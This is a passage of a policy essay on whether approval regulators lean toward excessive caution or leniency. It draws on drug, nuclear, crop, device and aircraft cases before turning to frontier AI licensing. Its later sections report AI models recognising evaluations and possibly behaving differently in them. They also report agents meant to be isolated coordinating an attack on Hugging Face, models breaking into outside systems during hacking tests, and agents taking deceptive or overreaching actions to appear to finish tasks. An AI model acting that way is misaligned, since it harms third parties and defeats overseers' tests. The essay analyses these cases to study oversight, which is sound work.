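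Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, model how this information affects buyers. They start with the same contest between company and regulator, so the regulator still makes both kinds of error. But because the regulator's standard is higher than the company's, the company runs more tests than it would on its own, and buyers know more about each product before they try it.

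In the second half of the model, buyers use one product at a time and learn from experience whether to switch. A buyer who is unsure about the alternatives stays with a mediocre product too long. With better information, people switch sooner to better products and respond more to lower prices. Buyers in this model always find a better product eventually, and approval shortens the delay. So approval could help patients even if it didn't make the average drug safer.

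The size of this benefit is hard to estimate. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, an earlier version, acknowledge that they leave out many of the costs of approval, and that the benefit disappears if people think the regulator is colluding with companies or being fooled by them. They cite a finding that Americans ate more of certain foods after states began to regulate their quality, but those states did not require approval before sale. Some of the FDA's critics can fairly be faulted for counting only safety in their cost-benefit studies, which misses any such gain. But it would be a mistake to assume the gain is big enough to offset the drug lag.

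### Doctors, courts and private certifiers

Critics of approval reply that others could provide much of this protection. Doctors can refuse to prescribe a doubtful drug, insurers can refuse to pay for it, and injured patients can sue. Private organisations could certify drugs, as they already certify electrical goods.

Off-label prescribing, the use of an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved, is the best available test of this idea. According to the Cato article, more than one in five outpatient prescriptions in the United States are off-label. The successes it lists include two valuable uses that doctors found before the FDA approved them. Doctors tried the antidepressant Prozac for premenstrual symptoms, and many women improved. Urologists treated bladder cancer with a tuberculosis vaccine, which is now standard treatment for some forms of the disease.

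Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, found that 73% of off-label use had little or no scientific support. Those uses may still have helped patients, but the finding suggests that doctors and insurers often don't require evidence when the law doesn't. In a 2016 study of about 46,000 patients in Quebec, Tewodros Eguale and colleagues found that side effects were 54% more common when doctors prescribed a drug off-label without strong evidence than when they prescribed it for an approved use. When strong evidence supported the off-label use, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Evidence seems to protect patients whether or not the regulator has approved that particular use.

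Doctors can also share a mistaken belief for years. In the 1980s many gave encainide and flecainide, two drugs for dangerous heart rhythms, to people who had only mild rhythm problems after a heart attack. The drugs steadied the heartbeat, but in a controlled trial funded by the US government, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The trial protected later patients, which the FDA's veto had not done because the agency had already approved both drugs. Governments can fund such trials whether or not they have a veto.

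Lawsuits give companies a strong reason to be careful, but winning one requires proof that most of thalidomide's American victims lacked. One family sued Merrell in 1964 and settled four years later on the condition that they keep quiet, so other families learned nothing from the case. Lawsuits work better when a regulator has already forced companies to keep records and report side effects.

Off-label prescribing also can't show how well doctors would manage without any approval, because every drug they prescribe this way has already passed safety tests for some other use, and doctors know its usual doses and side effects. The successes are a good argument for relaxing the requirement to prove that a drug works for each new purpose, but much weaker evidence about a new molecule that no regulator has examined.

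## Allowing for the regulator's own bias

The miss rate and the false-refusal rate depend on both the evidence and the officials who set the standard for approval. Those officials have careers and budgets to protect, which the comparison so far has left out.

We can add this to the rule for a single product by multiplying the harm from a false approval, L, by a weight, w. The regulator then refuses whenever the probability of danger is above

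B/(B + wL)

With the earlier invented values of B = 100 and L = 300, an unbiased regulator (w = 1) refuses approval when the chance of harm is above 25%. The threshold falls to 18% if the regulator counts harm from its approvals at one and a half times its true size (w = 1.5), and rises to 40% if it counts that harm at half its true size (w = 0.5). Critics of the FDA think its w is well above 1.

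### The invisible graveyard

When an approved drug kills patients, they can be identified, and their families can sue and talk to reporters. But patients who die while the FDA is still reviewing a drug that might have saved them seldom know it exists. Tabarrok says in the FEE article that they lie in an "invisible graveyard", and he thinks this difference in visibility is why the agency delays drugs.

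Henry Miller, a physician who led the FDA's review of the first genetically engineered insulin, saw this fear in his own supervisor. Eli Lilly applied for approval in May 1982, and Miller's team was ready to recommend it after four months. Miller wrote for the Cato Institute that his supervisor refused to sign because, if anything went wrong, people would say the agency had rushed. When the supervisor went on holiday a month later, Miller took the file to the next manager up, who signed it. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction* quotes an earlier version of the story, in which the supervisor agreed that the evidence for the drug was compelling.

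The story is good evidence that one official feared blame, but weaker evidence about the FDA, which approved the insulin in five months when its average approval time was 30.5 months.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, offer broader evidence. In the early 1980s they trained FDA officials in decision analysis and asked why they didn't want to rely on their best estimate of an uncertain risk. The most common answer was that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. In a later survey, published in 1999, Viscusi asked 91 state judges to imagine running a drug company and choosing between two dyes for medical scans. The old dye killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but scientists disagreed, and the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new dye was probably safer,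 57% of the judges chose the old one, mostly because they expected more trouble in court if a patient died from a drug with uncertain risks.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser think a regulator should, if anything, prefer the uncertain drug. Suppose a patient needs treatment twice, and the standard drug works half the time. A new drug also has an expected success rate of 50%, but its true rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. A patient who tries the new drug first, and goes back to the standard one if it fails, can expect 1.085 successes instead of 1. The gain comes from learning, and it exists only if the patient can still switch after a bad result.

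They also think that w should be 1, because patients simply want the best chance of staying alive. Their example is Zeckhauser's wife, who had advanced breast cancer in the 1990s. Her doctors were reluctant to give her a bone marrow transplant because the treatment itself killed 4% of patients. When the couple pressed them, the doctors guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by ten percentage points. She had the transplant and recovered. On those numbers, refusing would have made sense only if a death from the treatment were at least two and a half times as bad as a death from the cancer. But randomised trials reported from 1999 onwards found no clear survival benefit from bone marrow transplants for breast cancer. The doctors' guess was probably much too high, and a regulator would have had a good reason, unrelated to blame, to demand a trial first.

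The main difficulty with the evidence for over-caution is that an official who fears blame behaves in the same way as one who doubts an optimistic estimate. Viscusi and Zeckhauser concede that researchers have not documented the FDA's conservatism well.

### Why a regulator may lean towards approval

Carpenter, whose studies of deadlines and company behaviour came up earlier, explains the FDA's actions by its concern for its reputation. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), he says officials want the respect of several audiences, which want different things. He rejects the idea that drug companies control the agency, because they and the American Medical Association fought many of its new powers. He also rejects the idea that it simply obstructs, because it has been flexible about drugs for HIV and cancer. Miller replies in *Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's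 book in Issues in Science and Technology, that officials protect their reputations mainly by not approving anything that might do harm.

The AIDS epidemic tested both accounts. On 11 October 1988 at least 1,000 activists tried to shut down the FDA's headquarters. The group ACT UP had given demonstrators a handbook of more than forty pages on how drug approval worked. ACT UP wanted the FDA to work faster while keeping its standards for safety and efficacy, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). Eight days after the protest, the agency announced that companies with promising drugs for deadly diseases could skip the last phase of trials, which would cut development time by a third to a half. Its commissioner told reporters he had been working on the plan for four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required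 to Approve Drugs*. So the protest may have hastened the plan but did not create it.

If organised patients influence the regulator, it should approve drugs for their diseases faster. A Manhattan Institute study that Tabarrok co-wrote found that the FDA's cancer and antiviral divisions approved new drugs about twice as fast as the average for its drug centre. Those patients were very ill, but they also had some of the best-organised advocates in medicine. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* followed 1,080 drugs and found that the first drugs for a disease were approved faster than later ones, even though a regulator has seen less evidence about the first ones. Differences between diseases explained this better than differences between companies, which suggests that pressure from patients eases once they have some treatment.

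Blame can also push a regulator towards approval if a delay is easier to see than a mistake. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the user-fee deadlines had this effect. A missed deadline is obvious on the day, while a hasty approval may do no visible harm for years. Carpenter says in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* that the main penalty for missing a deadline is criticism from investors, analysts and patient groups. The pandemic had a similar effect without any deadline. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021) notes that mainstream columnists were by then attacking the FDA for its slowness over home tests.

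Funding is another possible source of bias. In the 2025 fiscal year, fees from drug companies covered $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion that the agency spent on drug review, or 77%, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Approving one more drug doesn't earn the agency more, because a formula in the law sets the total it aims to collect. The companies have their influence every five years, when the programme needs renewing and they negotiate the review goals with the FDA. The next agreement is due in Congress on 15 January 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. Carpenter would keep the revenue but call it a tax, and stop tying it to the agency's performance.

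Patients and companies both pushed for approval of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved it in 2021 although the agency's outside advisers had seen no good evidence that it worked, and the drug's maker gave it up less than three years later. Gonsalves (2023), in *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, blames patient groups as well as companies for such approvals. He was an AIDS activist, and he recalls that ACT UP soon learned to demand proof because many of the early drugs did little. It proposed giving patients unproven drugs for free while the trials continued, and tens of thousands of people received drugs this way.

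The FDA therefore doesn't have one fixed w. It was probably well above 1 in the early 1970s, when a commissioner complained that Congress had never investigated a failure to approve a drug (quoted in The Patriot Post, 2011). It has since come much closer to 1 for cancer and HIV drugs, and it may have been lower for a drug like aducanumab.

### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the standard example of a regulator that leans towards refusal. It took over reactor licensing in 1975, and between 1978 and 2012 it did not license the construction of any new power reactors. Applying is expensive even for small reactors. The developer NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing one application.

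The missing plants may have led to many deaths, because coal plants emit deadly particles. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 estimate that replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports that Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang found nearly 400 fewer plants worldwide after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster than expected from the earlier trend. They estimated that each additional plant would have saved more than 800,000 life-years. On that figure, a single plant would have saved more life-years than the user-fee deadlines did in a decade. The estimate assumes that the old rate of building would have continued and that reactors would have replaced fossil fuels, so it could be much too high, but even a much lower figure would imply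 an enormous loss.

Licensing explains only part of that loss. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive. The NRC licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, but the builders took more than eleven years to finish them and spent over twice the planned amount. Elected politicians also had their own reasons to oppose nuclear power. According to the abstract of the Chernobyl study, reprinted in *Real Green* (Lewis 2024), donations from fossil fuel interests became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power in Congress after the accident.

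The NRC's mandate also made it cautious, because for most of its history Congress asked it to protect the public from reactors but not from the coal plants that ran in their place. Industry fees pay for nearly all of the NRC's budget, but they did not make it lenient. It bills applicants by the hour, so a slow review brings in more money than a fast one. The FDA's fees did push it towards speed, because they came with deadlines.

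The NRC has been more lenient with plants that are already running. In 2001 its staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving less than half an inch of metal to hold in the coolant. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's finances had influenced the delay. A running plant's owner, workers and customers would notice its closure at once, but few people defend a plant that hasn't been built. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023) finds the same pattern more widely, with countries running older and less safe reactors for longer because new ones were delayed.

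### Genetically modified crops

Regulators in Europe and the United States have judged many of the same genetically modified crops on much the same evidence. American farmers now grow modified varieties on more than 90% of their maize, soybean and cotton land. The European Union allows its farmers to grow only one modified crop, a type of maize. European scientific advisers have repeatedly found other modified crops safe, but national governments have declined to approve them. In Washington, large seed companies and farmers who wanted the crops were influential. In Europe, environmental groups and wary shoppers were better organised, and few people expected to benefit from the crops.

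The harm to people is clearest in the case of Golden Rice. Its inventors announced it in 2000 as a way to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills children in poor countries. In 2021 the Philippines allowed farmers to plant it, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024 after Greenpeace and other groups sued. *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, 2014) estimates that ten years of delay led to the loss of at least 1.4 million life-years in India alone.

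That estimate assumes India could have started growing the rice in 2002. The first version contained little vitamin A, a much better one appeared only in 2005, and in trials reported in 2014 the rice still yielded less than local varieties. Plant breeding therefore accounts for part of the delay, and the loss caused by regulators was smaller than 1.4 million life-years, though probably still large. The children who would have benefited had no lobby, and most of their parents had never heard of the rice.

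Officials and judges responded to organised opponents of these crops. Blame for past disasters explains little here, because the crops had not caused one. American agencies can also be slow when a product fits none of their categories. Miller complains that the FDA decided to regulate a fast-growing salmon as an animal drug and took more than 20 years to review it.

### Medical devices

In the United States, makers of the riskiest medical devices must show the FDA through trials that a device is safe and effective. Europe long asked mainly whether a device was safe and performed as intended, and left the decision to private certifiers whom the manufacturer chose and paid. Thomas Hwang and colleagues compared 309 devices in the *BMJ* in 2016. They found safety alerts or recalls for 27% of those approved first in Europe and 14% of those approved first in the United States. Companies may have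 taken their riskier devices to Europe first, so the certifiers may not account for the whole gap.

Europe's patients got good devices sooner, so more recalls alone don't show that Europe chose badly. Matthew Grennan and Robert Town weighed the two effects in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), which used data from 2004 to 2013 on hospitals' purchases of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open blocked arteries, and the prices they paid. Doctors who are unsure about a new stent use it cautiously until they learn more. Trials speed up that learning but keep the stent off the market while they run. Grennan and Town fitted a model of this trade-off to the data and calculated how much patients and companies would gain under shorter or longer testing. They estimated that the American requirements were at about the best level and that Europe would have benefited from more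 testing. They also found that better monitoring after approval could have increased the gains further, so the best amount of testing before sale depends on how well doctors can learn afterwards.

Parker Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators* (2022), compared types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a lighter form of review with similar types that it had not moved. After the move, companies invented more, new firms entered the market, and serious injuries and deaths did not measurably increase. For some devices they fell, perhaps because lighter review removed the partial protection from lawsuits that full FDA approval gives companies. But the FDA moved devices that it already understood well, so the study shows that the agency had kept strict rules on familiar products for too long, but is much weaker evidence about new ones.

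The FDA also seems slower to approve the first device of its kind. Ariel Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first company in a new category waited about seven months longer for approval than the next one, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Reviews took longer when there were no written guidelines on what to test, and her evidence suggests that this explains the delay more than the new technology does.

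### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the opposite error when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor triggered software that Boeing had added to push the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

The FAA lets Boeing employees check much of the company's own work on the agency's behalf. It delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the MAX at first and 79 of 91 by late 2016, according to the transport department's inspector general. Boeing also made the software more powerful during development without making this clear to the FAA officials assessing it. The agency thus approved a design that some of its experts did not fully understand.

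The blame theory predicts that the FAA would at least have become cautious after the first crash. Instead, it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, even after estimating in December 2018 that an uncorrected fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did.

Boeing was the country's only maker of large airliners and was racing Europe's Airbus to sell a more efficient plane. It had far more engineers than the FAA, and Congress had spent years encouraging the agency to delegate more certification work. Passengers were spread across the world and had no reason to follow certification. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA became much stricter and kept the plane grounded for 20 months.

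### Which way an AI regulator would lean

There are several reasons to expect an AI regulator to be too cautious. If it approved a model that helped someone start an epidemic, everyone would know who had approved it, but nobody could name the patients who died because it refused a model that would have sped up medical research. The risks of a new frontier model are also uncertain in the way that put off the judges in the survey. And the agency would begin without settled tests, the lack of which seems to have slowed the FDA with new kinds of device.

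But frontier developers have more in common with Boeing than with a typical drug company. There are only a few, each would lose heavily if it were refused approval, and politicians see them as champions in a race with China. They also employ many of the people who understand the technology. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict rules. Everyone else would share the risk, but few of them would keep track of a licensing decision.

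Developers don't always want the same thing, however. Refusing one developer gives its rivals an opportunity, and in early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who support regulation. An agency might also favour companies it knows. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, an analysis of 766 drugs, attributes much of the large companies' advantage to the FDA's familiarity with them. Such a regulator could be too lenient with established developers and too strict with a newcomer, and both errors would protect the established developers.

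A lenient regulator could learn from near misses that its bar was too low before anyone died. The hole at Davis-Besse was physical, and repair workers could hardly overlook it. But if an AI model gave someone most of the help needed for a weapon and the plan failed for another reason, perhaps only the developer would have the records, and it might not check them. Without those records, the regulator would see a run of seemingly harmless approvals and might lower its bar further.

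No country has run an approval agency for frontier models long enough to show whether it would be too lenient or too strict, so the evidence has to come from other agencies. Their history suggests that a regulator's bias may change over time. The United States tightened its drug law after the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings and again after thalidomide, and the FAA tightened aircraft certification after the 737 MAX crashes. An AI regulator may likewise be too lenient until the first disaster and too strict for years afterwards. That would be especially bad if the first disaster could be catastrophic.

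Politics could push individual decisions toward approval or refusal. In 2005 the head of the FDA blocked over-the-counter sales of the Plan B contraceptive against the advice of the agency's own scientists. Miller says that under an earlier commissioner, officials approved a doubtful female condom on instructions from above and looked for reasons to refuse a hormone for dairy cows because the vice president disliked it. The government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 shows that American officials will stop an AI model even without a licensing law. A president could use approval power to reward or punish a developer and cite safety as the reason. Outsiders would find this hard to detect. Researchers found patterns in the FDA's behaviour by comparing hundreds of drugs, but a frontier AI regulator might decide on only a dozen or two models a year.

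How much a bias matters depends on the size of the loss. Suppose that reviewers of AI models faced the same trade-off between errors as in the earlier drug trial with 1,150 patients per group, and take the earlier invented values of B = 100, D = 5 and one dangerous product in ten. The value of the approval system per product is then:

| Regulator | Miss rate (m) | False-refusal rate (f) | Value if L = 300 | Value if L = 9,900 |
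|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | 4% | 18 | 882 |
| Middling | 2.5% | 15% | 11 | 947 |
| Strict | 1% | 25% | 2 | 953 |

The strict regulator eliminates nearly all the value of review when the loss is moderate. Strictness is best when the loss is very large, and leniency then reduces value by about 70 per product, more than four times the reduction from strictness in the moderate case. People who think AI models carry only ordinary risks should therefore worry most about a timid regulator, while those who think a catastrophe is possible should worry most about one that the developers have won over.

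## Judging how well a review could tell dangerous AI models from safe ones

The miss rates in that table came from a drug trial, where statisticians can work out in advance how often a useless drug will pass. Nobody can yet do this for a review of frontier AI models. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make drug approval workable. The regulator can say what the product is and who makes it. It has tests that measure the main risks, it knows when a company runs them, and a company could hardly develop and sell a drug in secret. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI met these conditions but thought it might later. At the end of 2026 the main developers are easy to name, but AI meets the other conditions only in part, and the tests are the biggest problem.

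### A product that keeps changing

Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so one patient's experience is some evidence of how the drug will affect the next. An AI product is a model together with the instructions, filters and other software around it, and a change to any of these can make it more or less dangerous. Customers can sometimes train the model further. Carpenter and Ezell see no clear point at which such changes create a new product that needs its own approval.

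Anthropic's models illustrate the difficulty. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, except that Fable has extra filters. An earlier version, Fable 5, passed some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, one testing company found this happened on about 8% of its tasks and published a score that blended the two models' answers. Another company published two scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Neither could test Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it to the public. The safeguards also changed quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models is dated 9 June, and two days later the company added a note that it had already altered how some safeguards behave.

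Requiring approval for every change of this kind would delay safety fixes along with other changes. If no changes needed approval, people would soon be using only versions the regulator had not reviewed. An agency could review only the changes that matter, but it would need good tests to identify them.

### Who builds the models

Training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies can do it. It also takes huge data centres, so the firms that supply the computing power might notice a training run that a developer had not reported. For now, this makes these developers about as easy to identify as drug companies.

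Carpenter and Ezell expect that cheaper training methods could change this. They also point out that the company deploying a model may not have built it and may not know enough to test it properly. If a developer publishes a model's files, anyone can alter the model without the regulator knowing who they are or seeing the altered version. In medicine, doctors and insurers help police how people use an approved drug, but AI has no comparable system yet.

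### Tests that models can recognise

Drug regulators mostly know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage and know from long experience how often it occurs. Evaluators of AI models test what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon, and how it tends to behave when nobody has asked for harm. Either result is useful only if the model acts in the test as it would in real use.

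AI models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked which were which. The score was how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the same ability in 37 open models, whose files anyone can download.

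Because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, their scores measure whether a model can recognise a test, not how often it suspects one unprompted. Evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of cases when its written reasoning mentioned a suspected test, compared with 39% otherwise. Part of the gap may come from the tasks, since an obviously dangerous request is easier both to recognise as a test and to refuse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which stating the suspicion had little effect on open models, and another in which it made the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic found internal signs of this in about 29% of the main behavioural tests of its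 Mythos Preview model, according to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*.

Test results are therefore probably too reassuring for some models, and nobody knows by how much. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a model's behaviour for the same reason.

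Tests of this kind also become less reliable over time. The Haiku tests were variations on three scenarios, including one about blackmail that Anthropic had made public earlier that year. In the study by Li and colleagues, Google's older model scored 76% and its newer one 87%, so a scenario that seems real to one model may not fool the next. Models can also learn published test questions during training. Li and colleagues designed their collection to let testers keep replacing the material. A drug regulator can use the same liver test for decades, but an AI regulator that took a year to adopt a standard test might find that the newest models recognised it.

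### Dangers too rare or too new to measure

No one can run anything like Pfizer's torcetrapib trial to measure the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that testers wanted to be 95% confident that a model would do something disastrous less than once in every 100 million uses. They would need about 300 million realistic trials without a disaster. A popular model could handle that many requests within days of its release.

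A review can also miss a danger because nobody thought of it. Carpenter and Ezell describe the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing can happen that is worse than what already has. Before 2008, American regulators tested whether large mortgage lenders could survive a crisis, but the tests did not include a big enough fall in house prices. AI testers face a harder version of this problem because a more capable model can do harm in ways that earlier models could not. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn against choosing the strictest rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

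### Harm before release

A regulator that decides only whether a model can be released to the public sees it after its developer has trained and tested it. In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of AI agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were exchanging messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

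OpenAI (2026) said that the more capable of the models involved was a research prototype "never intended for public release". The company would therefore never have submitted it for approval. A duty to report such attacks would not have stopped this one either, because according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know its agents were carrying it out.

In September Anthropic described four break-ins by its own models, one of which was also an internal research model. All four happened during hacking tests that the company regularly runs before release. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but an outside contractor had mistakenly left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The earliest break-in happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

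Official tests can also do harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had its own incident with Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

The damage from these incidents was far from catastrophic, and the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers. Anthropic's later checks suggest that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three break-ins the company studied most closely. A regulator could therefore have correctly approved the product that customers use without preventing any of the harm.

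Drug regulation had a similar gap until the 1963 rules, as Merrell's thalidomide giveaway showed. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run or certain later changes to a model. They add that an abandoned drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model and use it.

### What Anthropic's tests missed

Anthropic says its checks before release "did not warn us" that Mythos 5 had such serious faults. The company had trained two versions of the model, one with extra exercises that taught it to respect limits. In tests, the version without the exercises behaved slightly worse, but the gap was no bigger than the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it more pleasant to use. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed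 to the model's recklessness.

After the break-ins, Anthropic built simulations of similar situations and ran its models through them:

| Model | Did severe harm in a hacking exercise | Tried to cross a set boundary in other technical work | Attacked a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
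| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The new hacking exercise clearly separates Mythos 5 from the rest, so testers can build a useful test once they know what to look for. But which models a regulator would refuse depends on the test. If it refused any model that misbehaved in more than half of the runs, it would refuse only Mythos 5 on the first test, both Mythos 5 and Sonnet 4.6 on the second, and none of the five on the third.

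Anthropic is cautious about the exact figures because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with severe harm, the model had also correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. A model that recognises a test can therefore look more dangerous than it is, rather than safer, which can lead to a false refusal instead of a false approval.

The real incidents are also hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four break-ins, or one in 120 million. But in most of those transcripts, the model had little opportunity to break into anything. An earlier search covered about 141,000 hacking tests in which the company thought a model might have reached the internet, and it found three break-ins, or one in 47,000. Drug researchers avoid this problem because they know how many people took the drug.

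### What outside investigators can establish

A drug company must register its trials with the FDA before starting them, although many important medical trials still go unreported. AI developers keep less consistent records and have reasons not to share them. Regulators watch banks much more closely, and Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 government examiners in the United States.

The Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of what outsiders can learn when a developer gives them access. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 full records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This material let them reconstruct the attack day by day and revise part of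 OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had said that the models were trying to get the test's answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

Three people couldn't read all this material, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate, and left out earlier incidents in training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR says the report notes any important removals. Unlike a regulator with the legal power to demand access, METR depended on an invitation. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about the text.

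Deep access is most useful for finding out what has already happened. In a wider review in June, METR (2026) gave little weight to standard tests of how models tend to behave. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them, but it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. Such evidence can justify a warning about current models, but it helps much less in predicting whether the next one will do something no model has done before.

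### How the miss rate changes the comparison

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one frontier model in a thousand is dangerous (q = 0.001), a safe one brings a benefit of 100, the review refuses 10% of safe models, and delay subtracts 5 per model. In the earlier formula for the value of an approval system, false refusals and delay then subtract about 15 per model. The review breaks even when it prevents that much harm, which happens when the loss from a dangerous model is

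L = ((1 − q)fB + D) / (q(1 − m)) ≈ 15,000 / (1 − m)

The regulator could also simply refuse every model. That gives up the whole benefit of the safe ones but lets no dangerous one through.

| Miss rate (m) | Loss at which the review breaks even | Loss above which refusing every model beats the review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18,700 | 425,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 | 170,000 |
| 80% | 75,000 | 106,000 |
| 90% | 150,000 | 94,000 |

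For a review that misses 80% of dangerous models to break even, the loss must be four times as large as for a review that misses 20%. The review that misses 80% is also the best choice only in a narrow range of losses, from 75,000 to 106,000. Below that range free release is better, and above it refusing every model is better. A review that misses 90% refuses dangerous models no more often than safe ones, so it gives the regulator no information and is never the best choice. On these numbers, people who think the possible loss is enormous and the tests are poor have a better argument for stopping releases than for reviewing them.

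A review at release is also less useful if some of the harm happens before release. If half of the expected loss from a dangerous model arose during training and testing, the break-even point for a review with a 20% miss rate would rise from 18,700 to about 37,500.

Nobody knows the real miss rate. Testers missed the faults in Mythos 5, but calculating a rate would require a count of all the dangerous models they have examined. The share of models that are dangerous is just as uncertain. After the break-ins, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". It was right to reconsider, but a regulator would need a number to calculate with.

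### Whether a veto would produce better tests

Supporters of approval can reply that drug tests were also poor until a regulator had the power to demand better ones. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a regulator's veto leads to extra testing, and that whether this is good depends partly on how much the results benefit others. For AI, that benefit could be large, because when a test exposes a fault in one developer's model, rivals can learn what to look for in theirs.

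The history of drug testing supports this reply only in part. The FDA could demand good trials because scientists elsewhere had worked out how to run them. Its phased testing, for instance, owed much to cancer researchers, especially at the government's National Cancer Institute. Carpenter and Ezell note that the system took most of a century to develop and acknowledge that learning by experience is a bad plan if we can't recover from the first serious failure.

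Anthropic built its new tests within weeks, though no law required it to, after its models had broken into other people's computers and it had publicly disclosed the break-ins. A veto would give developers a reason to look for such faults earlier, but also a reason to prefer tests that their models pass, so the agency would need a way to check the tests.

One way to judge a review is to plant a fault in a model and see whether the review finds it. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to cheat, then tested it in a simulation where it could attack Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's ordinary models had carried out the attack, but the variant did in 38% of runs. A regulator could require every developer to show that its tests catch models like this one, and estimate a miss rate from the ones that got through. The estimate would probably be too low, because testers are more likely to find a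 fault that someone has already thought of.

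## Estimating what delay to frontier AI models costs

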